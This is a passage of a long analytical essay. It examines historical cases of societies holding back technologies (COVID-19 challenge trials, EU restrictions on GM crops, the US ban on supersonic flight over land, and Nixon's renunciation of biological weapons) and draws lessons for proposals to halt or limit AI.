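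AI Impacts dates the restraint to 1974, when a US law established institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. It argues that a board, much like a nuclear regulator, is blamed for a death in a trial it approved but not for deaths that a faster trial might have prevented. The people a faster trial might have saved are also hard to identify. Clearer Thinking, a podcast on which Morrison appeared, describes the boards as often "all brakes and no gas".

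During COVID-19, this caution seemed to do enormous harm. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed replacing the slow final stage of vaccine testing with challenge studies. AI Impacts estimates that not running such trials lost trillions of dollars and up to a million lives, assuming that they might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. Korzekwa's summary puts the deaths more cautiously at "many thousands".

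In early 2021, researchers in London infected volunteers in the first COVID-19 challenge study. American and British regulators had already authorized several vaccines by then, and the study was designed to find a suitable dose of the virus, not to test a vaccine.

### Would a challenge trial have saved a month?

Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that challenge trials could save one to eight months and between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. The higher figure for years of life is exactly eight times the lower, so the estimate amounts to 720,000 years for each month saved. A saving of eight months is very hard to believe, because American regulators authorized the first vaccines in December 2020, and Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith had only just published their proposal eight months earlier.

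Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, doubts that the trials would have saved much time. Before testing a vaccine, researchers had to manufacture a suitable strain of the virus, find a place to isolate volunteers, obtain approvals and run a dosing study. Experts' estimates for this preparation ranged from a few months to more than a year. Pfizer and Moderna began their large conventional trials on July 27, 2020, and had results in November because the virus was spreading so widely that participants caught it quickly. The strain that the National Institutes of Health ordered was not ready until after the first vaccines had been authorized.

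Supporters can reasonably reply that the preparations were slow because few people treated them as urgent; the agency did not ask for a draft protocol until July. But to beat the conventional trials by a month, researchers would have needed results by about October, roughly six months after the first proposal. The British team, which had government support and pushed hardest, needed about a year just to infect its first volunteers. Challenge trials might have gained a month if governments had committed to them in March or April 2020. Even then, regulators might not have accepted results from a few hundred young, healthy people, and an earlier license would have saved fewer lives if factories could not have produced the doses any sooner.

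Readers have raised other objections. One commenter on AI Impacts' summary denied that the vaccines had saved so many lives and thought their side effects were a reason to approve them more slowly. The denial fits badly with trials that found the leading vaccines more than 90% effective. The concern about side effects contains a fair point, since a small challenge trial would miss rare ones that a trial with tens of thousands of people might catch. A reader of another article doubted that researchers can learn enough from laboratory infections about how a vaccine performs against ordinary contagion.

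Challenge trials might have been more useful for choosing early among the dozens of candidate vaccines, or as a backup. Nobody knew in the spring of 2020 that the first vaccines would work so well. If they had failed, or if lockdowns had left too little virus circulating for ordinary trials, a challenge study that was ready to start could have saved many months.

Safety concerns can block the tests needed to resolve them, which was less of a problem for challenge trials than for geoengineering. Critics said that doctors knew too little about COVID-19 to give it to anyone, but hospitals were learning about it every day from ordinary patients, so evidence on the risk of death accumulated without a trial. In early data, that risk was about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300, for young people. By the time the London team sought approval, it estimated the risk for a suitable volunteer at 1 in 250,000. Long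 COVID remained a concern.

The drug companies had little reason to take on that risk. As Korzekwa acknowledges, Pfizer and Moderna would have sold about the same number of doses had their vaccines arrived a month earlier, and a volunteer's death could have ruined their reputations. Johnson & Johnson had more to gain, since its vaccine was behind the others and it feared that the virus might fade before its trial finished. It paid for a challenge strain, then dropped the idea when the ordinary trial went quickly. In Rosenheck's account, executives and health officials made these decisions, so AI Impacts' emphasis on ethics boards looks too narrow. The officials did cite ethics, however, and worried about losing the public's trust in vaccines.

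The US government had the strongest interest in speed, and it spent over $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, including production that began before anyone knew whether they worked. Officials gave up the time that challenge trials might have saved, but they had a well-funded alternative that most people found much easier to accept.

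## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops were already selling well in America when Europe turned against them, whereas hardly anyone had used solar geoengineering or COVID-19 challenge trials when governments and researchers held them back. Breeders make GM crops by adding genes to a plant, often from another species. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. The most important one in Europe is MON810, a maize to which the American company Monsanto added a bacterial gene. The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills the corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels through maize stalks.

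Alexander's description of GM crops in the EU as effectively stopped is accurate for cultivation, but farm animals there routinely eat imported GM soy.

### The halt in approvals

The EU approved MON810 for cultivation in 1998, when public opinion was already turning against GM food. American GM soybeans had reached European ports in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in early 1997. Though unrelated to GM crops, mad cow disease and Dolly probably made official assurances about food and biology harder to believe. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Britain's big supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999.

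The governments of Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg banned GM maize or rapeseed that the EU had approved, and the European Commission refused to challenge the bans, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM material. Together, these five countries had enough votes to prevent the majority that an approval needed.

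No law declared a moratorium, and the EU denied that one existed, but applications failed to reach the final stage of approval. The moratorium's dates are therefore open to dispute. The countries that later sued counted from October 1998. A World Trade Organization panel counted from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006), but August 2003 is only the month in which the panel was set up. The Congressional Research Service (2007) dates the next approval, of a maize for human consumption, to May 2004.

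By then the EU had written the rules that the five governments wanted. A 2001 directive required an environmental risk assessment for each GM crop and monitoring after approval, and limited each approval to ten years. Two 2003 regulations required companies to keep records of GM material along the supply chain and to label any food or feed in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient came from an approved GM crop. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that had eaten GM feed needed no label.

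Like the pause that ended at Asilomar, this one had a stated condition for ending. But European farmers gained almost nothing when it ended.

### Why so few crops got through

Since 2003 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed the safety of each crop, after which the member states vote. They usually deadlock, and the Commission can then decide alone. It has regularly used this power to approve imports but has been very reluctant to use it for cultivation. *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing* argues that the vote turns a scientific question into a political one, because a crop needs a qualified majority even when EFSA has found it safe. This is slightly too simple, since the Commission can approve a crop without that majority.

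In 2001 the American seed company Pioneer applied to grow an insect-resistant maize. An EU court ruled in 2013 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers discussed the crop in February 2014, nineteen governments opposed it and five supported it. Under the voting rules, nineteen were too few to reject it formally, but the Commission never approved it.

Companies responded by scaling back their plans for GM crops in Europe. The German chemical company BASF won approval for a GM starch potato in 2010, found little demand, and in 2012 moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new crops in the EU. MON810 is still the only GM crop that European farmers may plant.

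Labelling rules had a large effect without banning anything. In a US Department of Agriculture report on Spain, *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, Guerrero (2025) finds that most food manufacturers there removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label their products. Spaniards are fairly relaxed about GM food and worry more about pesticide residues, but manufacturers' caution has left them almost no labelled products to choose from. Labelling also leads farmers to plant more conventional maize, because maize that can go into human food sells for a better price. Elsewhere, growers have also had to worry about activists destroying their fields.

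### The WTO ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina began a case at the WTO in May 2003. WTO rules let a country require approval to protect food safety or plant health, but the approval process must not cause undue delay, and any restrictions must be based on a risk assessment. In September 2006 the panel found undue delay in the general halt and in the handling of 24 of the 27 products at issue. It also ruled against all the national bans.

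The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe. It treated the general halt as a delay in making decisions rather than a safety measure in itself, so it did not have to consider whether science justified the halt. It did consider this for the national bans. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel found that none of the bans was based on a proper risk assessment, although nothing in the record suggested that there was too little evidence to do one.

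The EU did not appeal, and the ruling changed little on European farms. Canada settled in July 2009 and Argentina in March 2010, both in return for regular talks, while the United States reserved its right to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). In December 2010 the EU said it had authorized 34 GM products since the panel was established, and the United States replied that the EU had authorized none since August (WTO 2010). Most of the authorizations were for import. Complainants could use trade law to press the EU for decisions, but not to make shops stock the products. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* still lists the American complaint as pending.

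### The opt-out and the gene-editing ruling

In 2015 the EU gave its members a legal way to do much of what the panel had condemned. Under a new directive, a government could ban the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, without showing that the crop was dangerous. Guerrero lists only nine countries that chose not to opt out, plus the Belgian region of Flanders. A US Department of Agriculture report, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021), counts nineteen countries with a ban in all or part of their territory.

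Some supporters of GM crops had accepted the directive as a compromise. They expected that if governments opposed to GM crops could ban them at home, those governments would have less reason to block them in other countries. Guerrero thinks this is probably why Spain voted for the directive. The compromise failed, as the EU has approved no new GM crop for cultivation since.

In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fall under the 2001 directive's restrictions on GM crops. The directive exempts plants bred by older methods, which use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, but the court decided that this exemption did not cover gene editing, which can make a single chosen change. A plant with one known mutation therefore needed a GM assessment before it could be sold, even though plants with many unknown mutations did not. The ruling followed from the wording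 of the directive, which legislators had passed before these editing tools existed, so they had never decided to restrict gene editing after weighing its risks.

### How much less Europe planted

The EU grew 70,317 hectares of GM crops in 2024, according to the French food safety agency, ANSES. All of it was MON810 maize, and nearly all of it was in Spain. Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops* gives the GM crop areas for the largest growers in the Americas.

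| Place | GM crops in 2024, million hectares |
|---|---|
| United States | 75.4 |
| Brazil | 67.9 |
| Argentina | 23.8 |
| Canada | 11.7 |
| European Union | 0.07 |

The world total that year was 209.8 million hectares, according to AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* (2025), so about one hectare in every 3,000 was in the EU.

Regulation explains only part of the difference. Much of the American area is soybeans and cotton, which Europe grows on a far smaller scale, and MON810 is worth paying for only where corn borers are a serious pest. Even in Spain, which has allowed it throughout, it covered only about a third of the maize area in the mid-2010s. The EU's MON810 area has also halved since 2014, from 143,000 hectares, partly because Spain grew less maize of any kind when water was short. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* notes that farmers in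 Romania, the Czech Republic and Slovakia voluntarily stopped planting it between 2015 and 2017.

Still, regulation is part of the reason MON810 became unattractive. Guerrero calls it obsolete, and seed companies have less and less reason to supply such a small market. European farmers can plant only this variety from the 1990s, while farmers in other countries can buy newer ones. Europeans' limited interest in MON810 is therefore weak evidence of what they would plant if they could choose freely.

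### What farmers gave up

Romania offers the most direct evidence. Its farmers began planting herbicide-tolerant GM soybeans in 1999. By 2006 they were growing them on 137,000 hectares, which was 68% of the country's soybean land and about twice the GM area of the whole EU today. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that average yields rose by more than 30% and that soybeans became the most profitable arable crop in Romania. Most countries could probably expect a smaller yield gain, since it came from better weed control and depends on how bad the weeds were before. When Romania joined the EU in January 2007, its farmers had to stop planting the soybeans because the EU had not approved them for cultivation.

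*Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) estimates that GM crops raised farm incomes worldwide by $384.9 billion over 29 years, or $106 per hectare planted. About two thirds came from higher production and the rest from lower costs. Brookes has long produced such estimates by applying the yield and cost effects reported in field studies to the area planted. The seed industry has funded some earlier editions. A more basic problem is that farmers who choose GM seed tend to be those who gain most from it, so the average would overstate what other farmers would gain.

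If farmers planted GM varieties on 30% of the EU's 10 million or so hectares of maize, the share Spain has reached, and gained Brookes's average of $106 per hectare, they would earn about $320 million more a year. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because that average includes cotton and soybeans and because newer crops might have spread further than MON810 did. But EU farms produce more than €500 billion worth of goods a year, so even a billion dollars would be a small loss.

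The governments that blocked the crops also would not have gained much from them. Most of the benefit would have gone to farmers and seed companies, while shoppers could expect slightly cheaper food at best. People who disliked the idea of GM food therefore gave up very little by opposing it.

### Feed imports and planting elsewhere

Europe kept importing GM crops. Spain imports nearly six million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for its livestock, almost all of it genetically modified. According to Guerrero, non-GM meal makes up barely 2% of sales. Practically all feed on the Spanish market is labelled as GM, which does not deter farmers, and the pork and milk from animals raised on it carry no GM label. European governments therefore kept GM crops out of their own fields while depending on GM crops grown abroad.

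The rules disrupted the maize trade more than the soybean trade. American farmers planted new GM maize varieties before the EU had approved them for import, and a shipment could contain traces of any of them. American maize exports to Spain collapsed after 1998, and traders turned to Brazil, Ukraine and other EU countries. American and EU approvals have since come closer together, and Guerrero expected American shipments to exceed two million tonnes in the 2024/25 season.

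Europe slowed the adoption of GM crops in its own market, but they kept spreading elsewhere. The world's GM area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. China's area grew by 79% in a year, and Ghana planted its first GM crop, a cowpea.

Wheat is a partial exception. Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004 after buyers in Japan and Europe made clear they would refuse it and North American farmers feared losing those customers. A large importer can influence what others grow, at least when it would reject the whole harvest. Europe could not credibly threaten to do that with soybeans, because its livestock farmers had no adequate substitute.

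### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

The EU has loosened the rules for gene-edited crops, though not for older GM crops. The European Commission proposed the change in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16 but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then edited plants remain under the old law, so they will have been regulated under the court's ruling for ten years.

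The regulation covers plants in which breeders have changed existing DNA at a chosen place or added genes from a species that could naturally crossbreed with the plant. It divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plant is exempt from GM law. Seed bags must carry a label, but food does not need one. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels. Governments may ban their cultivation.

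A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot qualify for Category 1, however small the edit, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow worldwide have at least one of these traits. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The law does not cover animals or microorganisms, which *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists among its limitations.

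Much of the law's detail is unfinished. Under the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the act that will define the verification procedure is due in early 2028, a few months before the law applies. The campaign group GMWatch says in its *Review 606* that opponents are launching lawsuits against the regulation. In England, which loosened its own rules earlier, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping mandatory labels for gene-edited plants.

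### Restraint without agreement on harm

European governments kept these restrictions for more than 25 years without a GM disaster and against much of the advice of their own scientific agency, EFSA. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026), written for EFSA, found no evidence that growing MON810 in 2024 had caused unexpected harm to people, animals or the environment. It noted some uncertainty about how well farmers follow the rules for preventing resistant insects where small fields are clustered. That uncertainty justifies careful management, but hardly a ban across most of Europe.

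GM crops show that a society can hold back a profitable technology without a disaster or a scientific consensus that it is dangerous. The LessWrong commenter doubted that AI could be stopped without one of these. Opponents of GM crops did not have to prove harm, because crops needed approval before anyone could grow them, and a minority of governments could block it. The commenter's other two difficulties did not arise, however. Europe lost little by refusing the crops, partly because few of its farmers had come to depend on them, and it could act alone because a country that grew more GM maize did not threaten its neighbors.

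The case is less encouraging for anyone who wants restrictions to change with the evidence. Because the restrictions did not depend on proof of a particular harm, years of monitoring that found none did little to loosen them. A legal definition also extended them to gene-edited crops, and the EU took eight years to pass a law changing that, even with the Commission in favor. Anyone who wants to halt AI until it is shown to be safe would have to decide in advance what evidence would end the halt and who would have the authority to judge that evidence sufficient.

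## The ban on supersonic flight over land

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land depends only on an aircraft's speed, whereas European officials had to judge each GM crop separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, adopted the ban in 1973, and it has kept airliners below the speed of sound over the country ever since. It is hard to say how much anyone lost because of the ban, since Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to stay in service for long, never paid for itself, even on ocean routes.

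### Who hears a sonic boom

A moving aircraft sends out pressure waves. Above the speed of sound (Mach 1, about 660 miles an hour at airliners' cruising altitude), it overtakes its own waves, which build up into shock waves. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that these merge on their way down into two sudden changes in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People below hear a loud crack, like thunder. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf).

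The boom follows the aircraft along the ground for as long as it flies faster than Mach 1, rather than happening only once as it passes that speed. Researchers in the 1960s found annoyed residents up to 16 miles to either side of a flight path. At that width, one flight from New York to Los Angeles would disturb people across roughly 70,000 square miles, about the size of North Dakota.

Supersonic flight saves passengers a few hours but does nothing for the people underneath. Most of those people are not the airline's customers, so the airline has little commercial reason to care about them. A government that stops these flights over land is therefore preventing harm to third parties, which AI Impacts requires for a case to count as a resisted temptation.

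### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

In 1963 the US government decided to help pay for a supersonic airliner to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were developing. To test whether the public would tolerate the noise, military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City from February to July 1964, usually eight a day, in the morning and early afternoon. Time reported that one woman complained her furniture was shrinking and that somebody threatened to throw a bomb at the mayor.

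*Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) describes what residents told University of Chicago researchers, who interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each. The researchers presented the interview as a general survey about living in the area so that people would not slant their answers.

| Period in 1964 | Median boom near the flight path | More than a little annoyed | Felt like complaining | Could not live with eight booms a day |
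|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 – April 19 | 1.13 psf | 37% | 16% | Under 10% |
| April 20 – June 14 | 1.23 psf | 44% | 23% | 19% |
| June 15 – July 25 | 1.60 psf | 56% | 22% | 27% |

Borsky emphasized that the overwhelming majority thought they could learn to live with the booms. But in an area of 750,000 people, the 27% who thought they could not would number about 200,000, and a national airline network would have exposed many other cities to them.

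The 27% may be somewhat too high for Oklahoma City, because Borsky left out the 29% of residents who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed, and those residents reported less annoyance. But the jets never flew at night, and the booms were weaker than planned. In the last seven weeks the pilots aimed for 2.0 psf, but only 22% of the booms near the flight path were that strong. The city also depended heavily on aviation, although residents with jobs or relatives in the industry were about as annoyed as everyone else.

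Opinion worsened over the six months, and Borsky tried to find out whether people were losing patience or the booms were getting stronger. He compared groups who had heard booms of similar strength at different times. Among people living closest to the flight path, 38% were annoyed in the first period, compared with 37% of those at a middle distance in the second and 38% of the most distant group in the third. So strength seems to have mattered much more than months of exposure, and a quieter aircraft would probably have annoyed fewer people.

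Whether residents could accept the booms also depended partly on their beliefs. About four in ten thought the booms had damaged their homes, though engineers found no significant damage to the test houses they had fitted with instruments. At the end of the study, 92% of people who considered the airliner essential, the booms unavoidable and the damage imaginary could accept eight booms a day, compared with 57% of those who believed the opposite. Fewer than 5% of residents called the FAA to complain, so officials who relied on complaints would have missed most of the annoyance.

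### A vote on money and a rule about speed

In April 1970 the FAA proposed to ban civil supersonic flight over the United States. Eleven months later Congress stopped paying for the supersonic airliner that Boeing was designing, after a Senate vote of 51 to 46. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise around airports, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer. Boeing could have continued with its own money but did not, which suggests that it expected too little profit to take on the risk alone. But by then Boeing and the airlines also had good reason to expect that the aircraft would have to slow down over land.

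The FAA issued the final rule in March 1973, almost three years before Concorde carried its first paying passengers. It prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorization. By the FAA's current account, the agency said at the time that it wanted to protect people from sonic booms and had no objection to speed itself. It chose a speed limit because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. It also thought that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created the authorizations partly to let someone demonstrate this.

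Because the rule limited speed rather than noise, it weakened the incentive to build quieter aircraft. If a manufacturer had found a way to remove nine tenths of the boom, it might have been able to sell aircraft for supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles under a noise limit. With the speed limit in place, it would have paid for the quieter design without gaining any new routes, because authorizations to exceed the limit covered only research and testing.

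A manufacturer could still hope that a successful design would persuade the FAA to change the rule, and some research continued. In 2003 NASA and Northrop Grumman reshaped the body of a fighter jet and reduced its boom by about a third. The business jet maker Gulfstream patented a long nose spike for the same purpose. But the FAA has issued only four authorizations for supersonic flight, the first in 2003, so for thirty years nobody used one to show that a quieter aircraft was possible.

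The FAA did manage to write a rule about the boom itself for flights over the sea. People on the coast were hearing booms from aircraft that had not yet reached American waters, and in 1978 the agency required aircraft flying to or from American airports to keep their booms from reaching the country. This rule was probably easier to apply than a noise limit over land, because a crew could comply by slowing down far enough from shore.

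### Would the market have failed anyway?

Concorde's commercial record gives good reason to doubt that the ban was what kept supersonic airliners from catching on. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with about four times as many seats. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, bought it, and only 14 aircraft entered airline service. The British and French governments never recovered their development costs.

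The American ban still allowed Concorde to fly supersonically over the Atlantic between London and New York, probably the best route in the world for a fast, expensive airliner. It also left manufacturers free to build a successor for ocean routes when oil was cheap in the late 1980s and 1990s, but none did. If the ban had been the only obstacle, at least one manufacturer should have found those routes attractive enough to build for.

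But the ban may also have contributed to supersonic flight's poor results over the ocean. Manufacturers have to recover their development costs from the aircraft they sell. Without coast-to-coast flights in America, airlines needed fewer aircraft, so each had to cover a larger share of those costs. Concorde's makers considered a version with better engines but dropped it for lack of orders. Similarly, the lack of new reactors made it harder for nuclear engineers to learn how to build them cheaply.

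The timing of the lost orders doesn't settle whether airlines rejected Concorde because of the ban or for commercial reasons. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, two months before the final rule and well before the oil embargo that autumn. That suggests a commercial decision, although both airlines had known about the proposed ban for almost three years. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but ended passenger service in 1978 after about seven months. The aircraft was so unreliable that its failure is little guide to demand for supersonic flights over land.

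The airlines' forecasts from before 1973 could provide better evidence. The ban was unnecessary if they expected to lose money even with unrestricted flights over land, but it was probably decisive if they expected a profit only with those flights. Sales of small supersonic jets to private owners, who care less about fuel, would also help, especially if buyers lost interest when told they could use them only over water. On the present evidence, high costs would probably have kept supersonic airliners rare in the 1970s even without the ban. The ban is more likely to have mattered later, by discouraging work on quieter and smaller aircraft.

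The FAA's analysis is little help in valuing what the country gave up. The only savings the FAA could quantify from replacing the ban were about $2.4 million over five years, all from less paperwork. It had no estimate of the future industry's revenue, routes or ticket prices.

### The attempt to repeal the ban

On June 6, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The agency's proposal, published in the summer of 2026, would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the overpressure on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the median boom near the flight path in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests.

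The FAA expects the first operators to meet this limit with a technique called Mach cutoff. The aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which bends the shock waves back upward before they reach the ground. People may still hear a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. Boom Supersonic, an American company that is developing an airliner, demonstrated the technique with its XB-1 test aircraft on February 10, 2025. NASA had demonstrated it in earlier research.

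NASA's experimental X-59 uses a different method. Its shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people should hear a soft thump. NASA was testing the aircraft when the government announced the proposed rule (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). The rule would still forbid a thump above 0.11 psf, even if hardly anyone minded it. The FAA wants more research before it allows louder flights.

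Opponents dislike the proposal for other reasons. In *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*, De Vries (2026) reports that the environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club asked the FAA to keep the ban. Acoustics experts told the agency that overpressure does not capture how loud or bothersome a boom is. Two booms with the same peak overpressure can sound quite different, though this matters less with a limit as low as 0.11 psf.

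The ban was still in force on August 25, 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the legal position. The public comment period had closed eight days earlier, and the executive order gives the FAA until June 2027 to finish the noise standards. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight as long as no boom reaches the ground, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*. The bill had not become law by August.

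Even a final rule would not bring supersonic passenger flights immediately. The FAA still has to set limits on takeoff and landing noise, and only two manufacturers are developing supersonic aircraft to carry passengers in the United States. The repeal will also be an imperfect test of whether the ban held the market back. Mach cutoff works only up to about Mach 1.3. At Mach 1.2, an aircraft would take about 30% less time to cruise a given distance than an ordinary airliner at Mach 0.85, whereas Concorde's Mach 2 would save more than half. Low ticket sales for the slower supersonic flights would not show that passengers would have refused the faster ones that the 1973 rule prevented.

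### Why a speed limit lasted fifty years

The rule was easy to enforce because controllers can follow an aircraft's speed on radar and thousands of people would hear a serious violation. It affected very few companies, and any foreign airline that wanted to land in New York had to obey it. Airlines could hardly escape the rule by moving abroad, because their flights between American cities would still be subject to it.

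The ban covers only civil aircraft. The armed forces kept their supersonic jets and continued to fly them over parts of the country. The United States therefore gave up a commercial convenience of doubtful value without giving up a capability that mattered for defense. The case is good evidence that a clear limit can last, but weak evidence that a government would accept one that put it behind a military rival.

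The speed limit's simplicity made it enforceable but also hard to revise. The FAA said in 1973 that quieter supersonic flight might become possible, but it did not say how quiet it would have to be, so no test result could automatically end the ban. The proposed noise limit is closer to the actual harm but harder to check. A speed reading is enough now, but inspectors would need microphones under the route or a reliable model of the weather and the aircraft. Anyone setting a threshold for AI, such as a cap on training compute, would face a similar choice between limiting what is easy to measure and limiting what does the harm.

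## The renunciation of biological weapons

The supersonic ban did not cover military aircraft, so it could not put the United States behind a rival. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had gone much further by giving up all biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Joy later cited this decision as a precedent for relinquishing dangerous technologies. Nixon's decision led to a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The Soviet Union also joined, but then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

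### The Geneva Protocol and the American program

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons and poison gas in war. It did not prohibit making or storing them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate with them, so in practice these governments had promised only not to use them first. Japan signed the protocol without ratifying it and used biological weapons in China in the 1930s and 1940s. The US Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974.

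The United States started its biological weapons program during the Second World War and ran it from what is now Fort Detrick, Maryland. By the late 1960s the Army had a stockpile ready for use. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the program had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort" just when Nixon ended it.

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. In February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

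### The reasons in the declassified papers

The review behind the decision began after the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a study in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the government's chemical and biological programs, according to documents collected in Wampler (2001), *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a year earlier thousands of sheep had died in Utah after the Army tested nerve gas nearby. The ambassador to the United Nations, Charles Yost, warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the American position remained unsettled, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wanted Nixon to publicize any renunciation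 widely because he thought years of inconsistent policy had made people cynical.

Officials also doubted that the weapons were useful, because their effects were hard to predict and could not be stopped once the weapons were released. Nixon spoke of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A panel of presidential science advisers and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had already recommended giving up all offensive work. Meselson sent his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, papers arguing that the weapons carried high risks and added little to the American arsenal.

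The US nuclear arsenal made biological weapons look even less necessary. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled Nixon saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Meselson also argued that the United States would be better off if nobody had biological weapons, even if that meant going without them itself. Nuclear weapons were so expensive that only a few countries had them, but biological weapons might let a much poorer country kill on a similar scale. The American program was doing the difficult research for anyone who could copy it.

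### Did Nixon give up anything useful?

The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker read the 1969 review as concluding that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. The weapons Nixon kept support this reading. He renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept a stockpile for retaliation, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Wampler's introduction therefore goes too far in describing the decision as ending the offensive chemical program as well. When officials considered toxins separately, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, thought only one toxin in the program deserved further research. Britain had already dropped its own offensive program in the 1950s, after it acquired nuclear weapons.

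In 1969 it was not obvious that a nuclear power had no use for biological weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive biological capability, but the other agencies overruled them. A retired general who had led the program had argued in 1964 that biological weapons could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Unlike mirror bacteria, these weapons existed, and the Army had spent a quarter of a century developing them. The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal, yet its leaders considered biological weapons worth an enormous effort.

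The evidence suggests that Nixon showed restraint in giving up biological weapons but sacrificed little, because they had modest military value and keeping them was politically damaging. The decision also fits AI Impacts' definition of a resisted temptation poorly, because American officials mainly feared what would happen to the United States if others copied the weapons. Grace's doubt that such weapons are useful at all was reasonable in the American case.

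### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons, separate from the slower talks on chemical weapons, and Nixon supported it. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile biological weapons. They may still work with dangerous organisms for peaceful or protective purposes, so whether an activity breaks the treaty often depends on its purpose. By September 2025 the convention had 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025).

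The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Soviet governments had long resisted inspections on their territory, and American officials doubted that inspectors could reliably find a biological program. The Americans also had less reason to insist on inspections because the United States was giving up its biological weapons with or without a treaty. Nixon (1969) told the public that neither the convention nor the limits on American research would leave the country vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who ignored the rules.

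The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile* records that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Between those dates, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organization that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business but did secret weapons work. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

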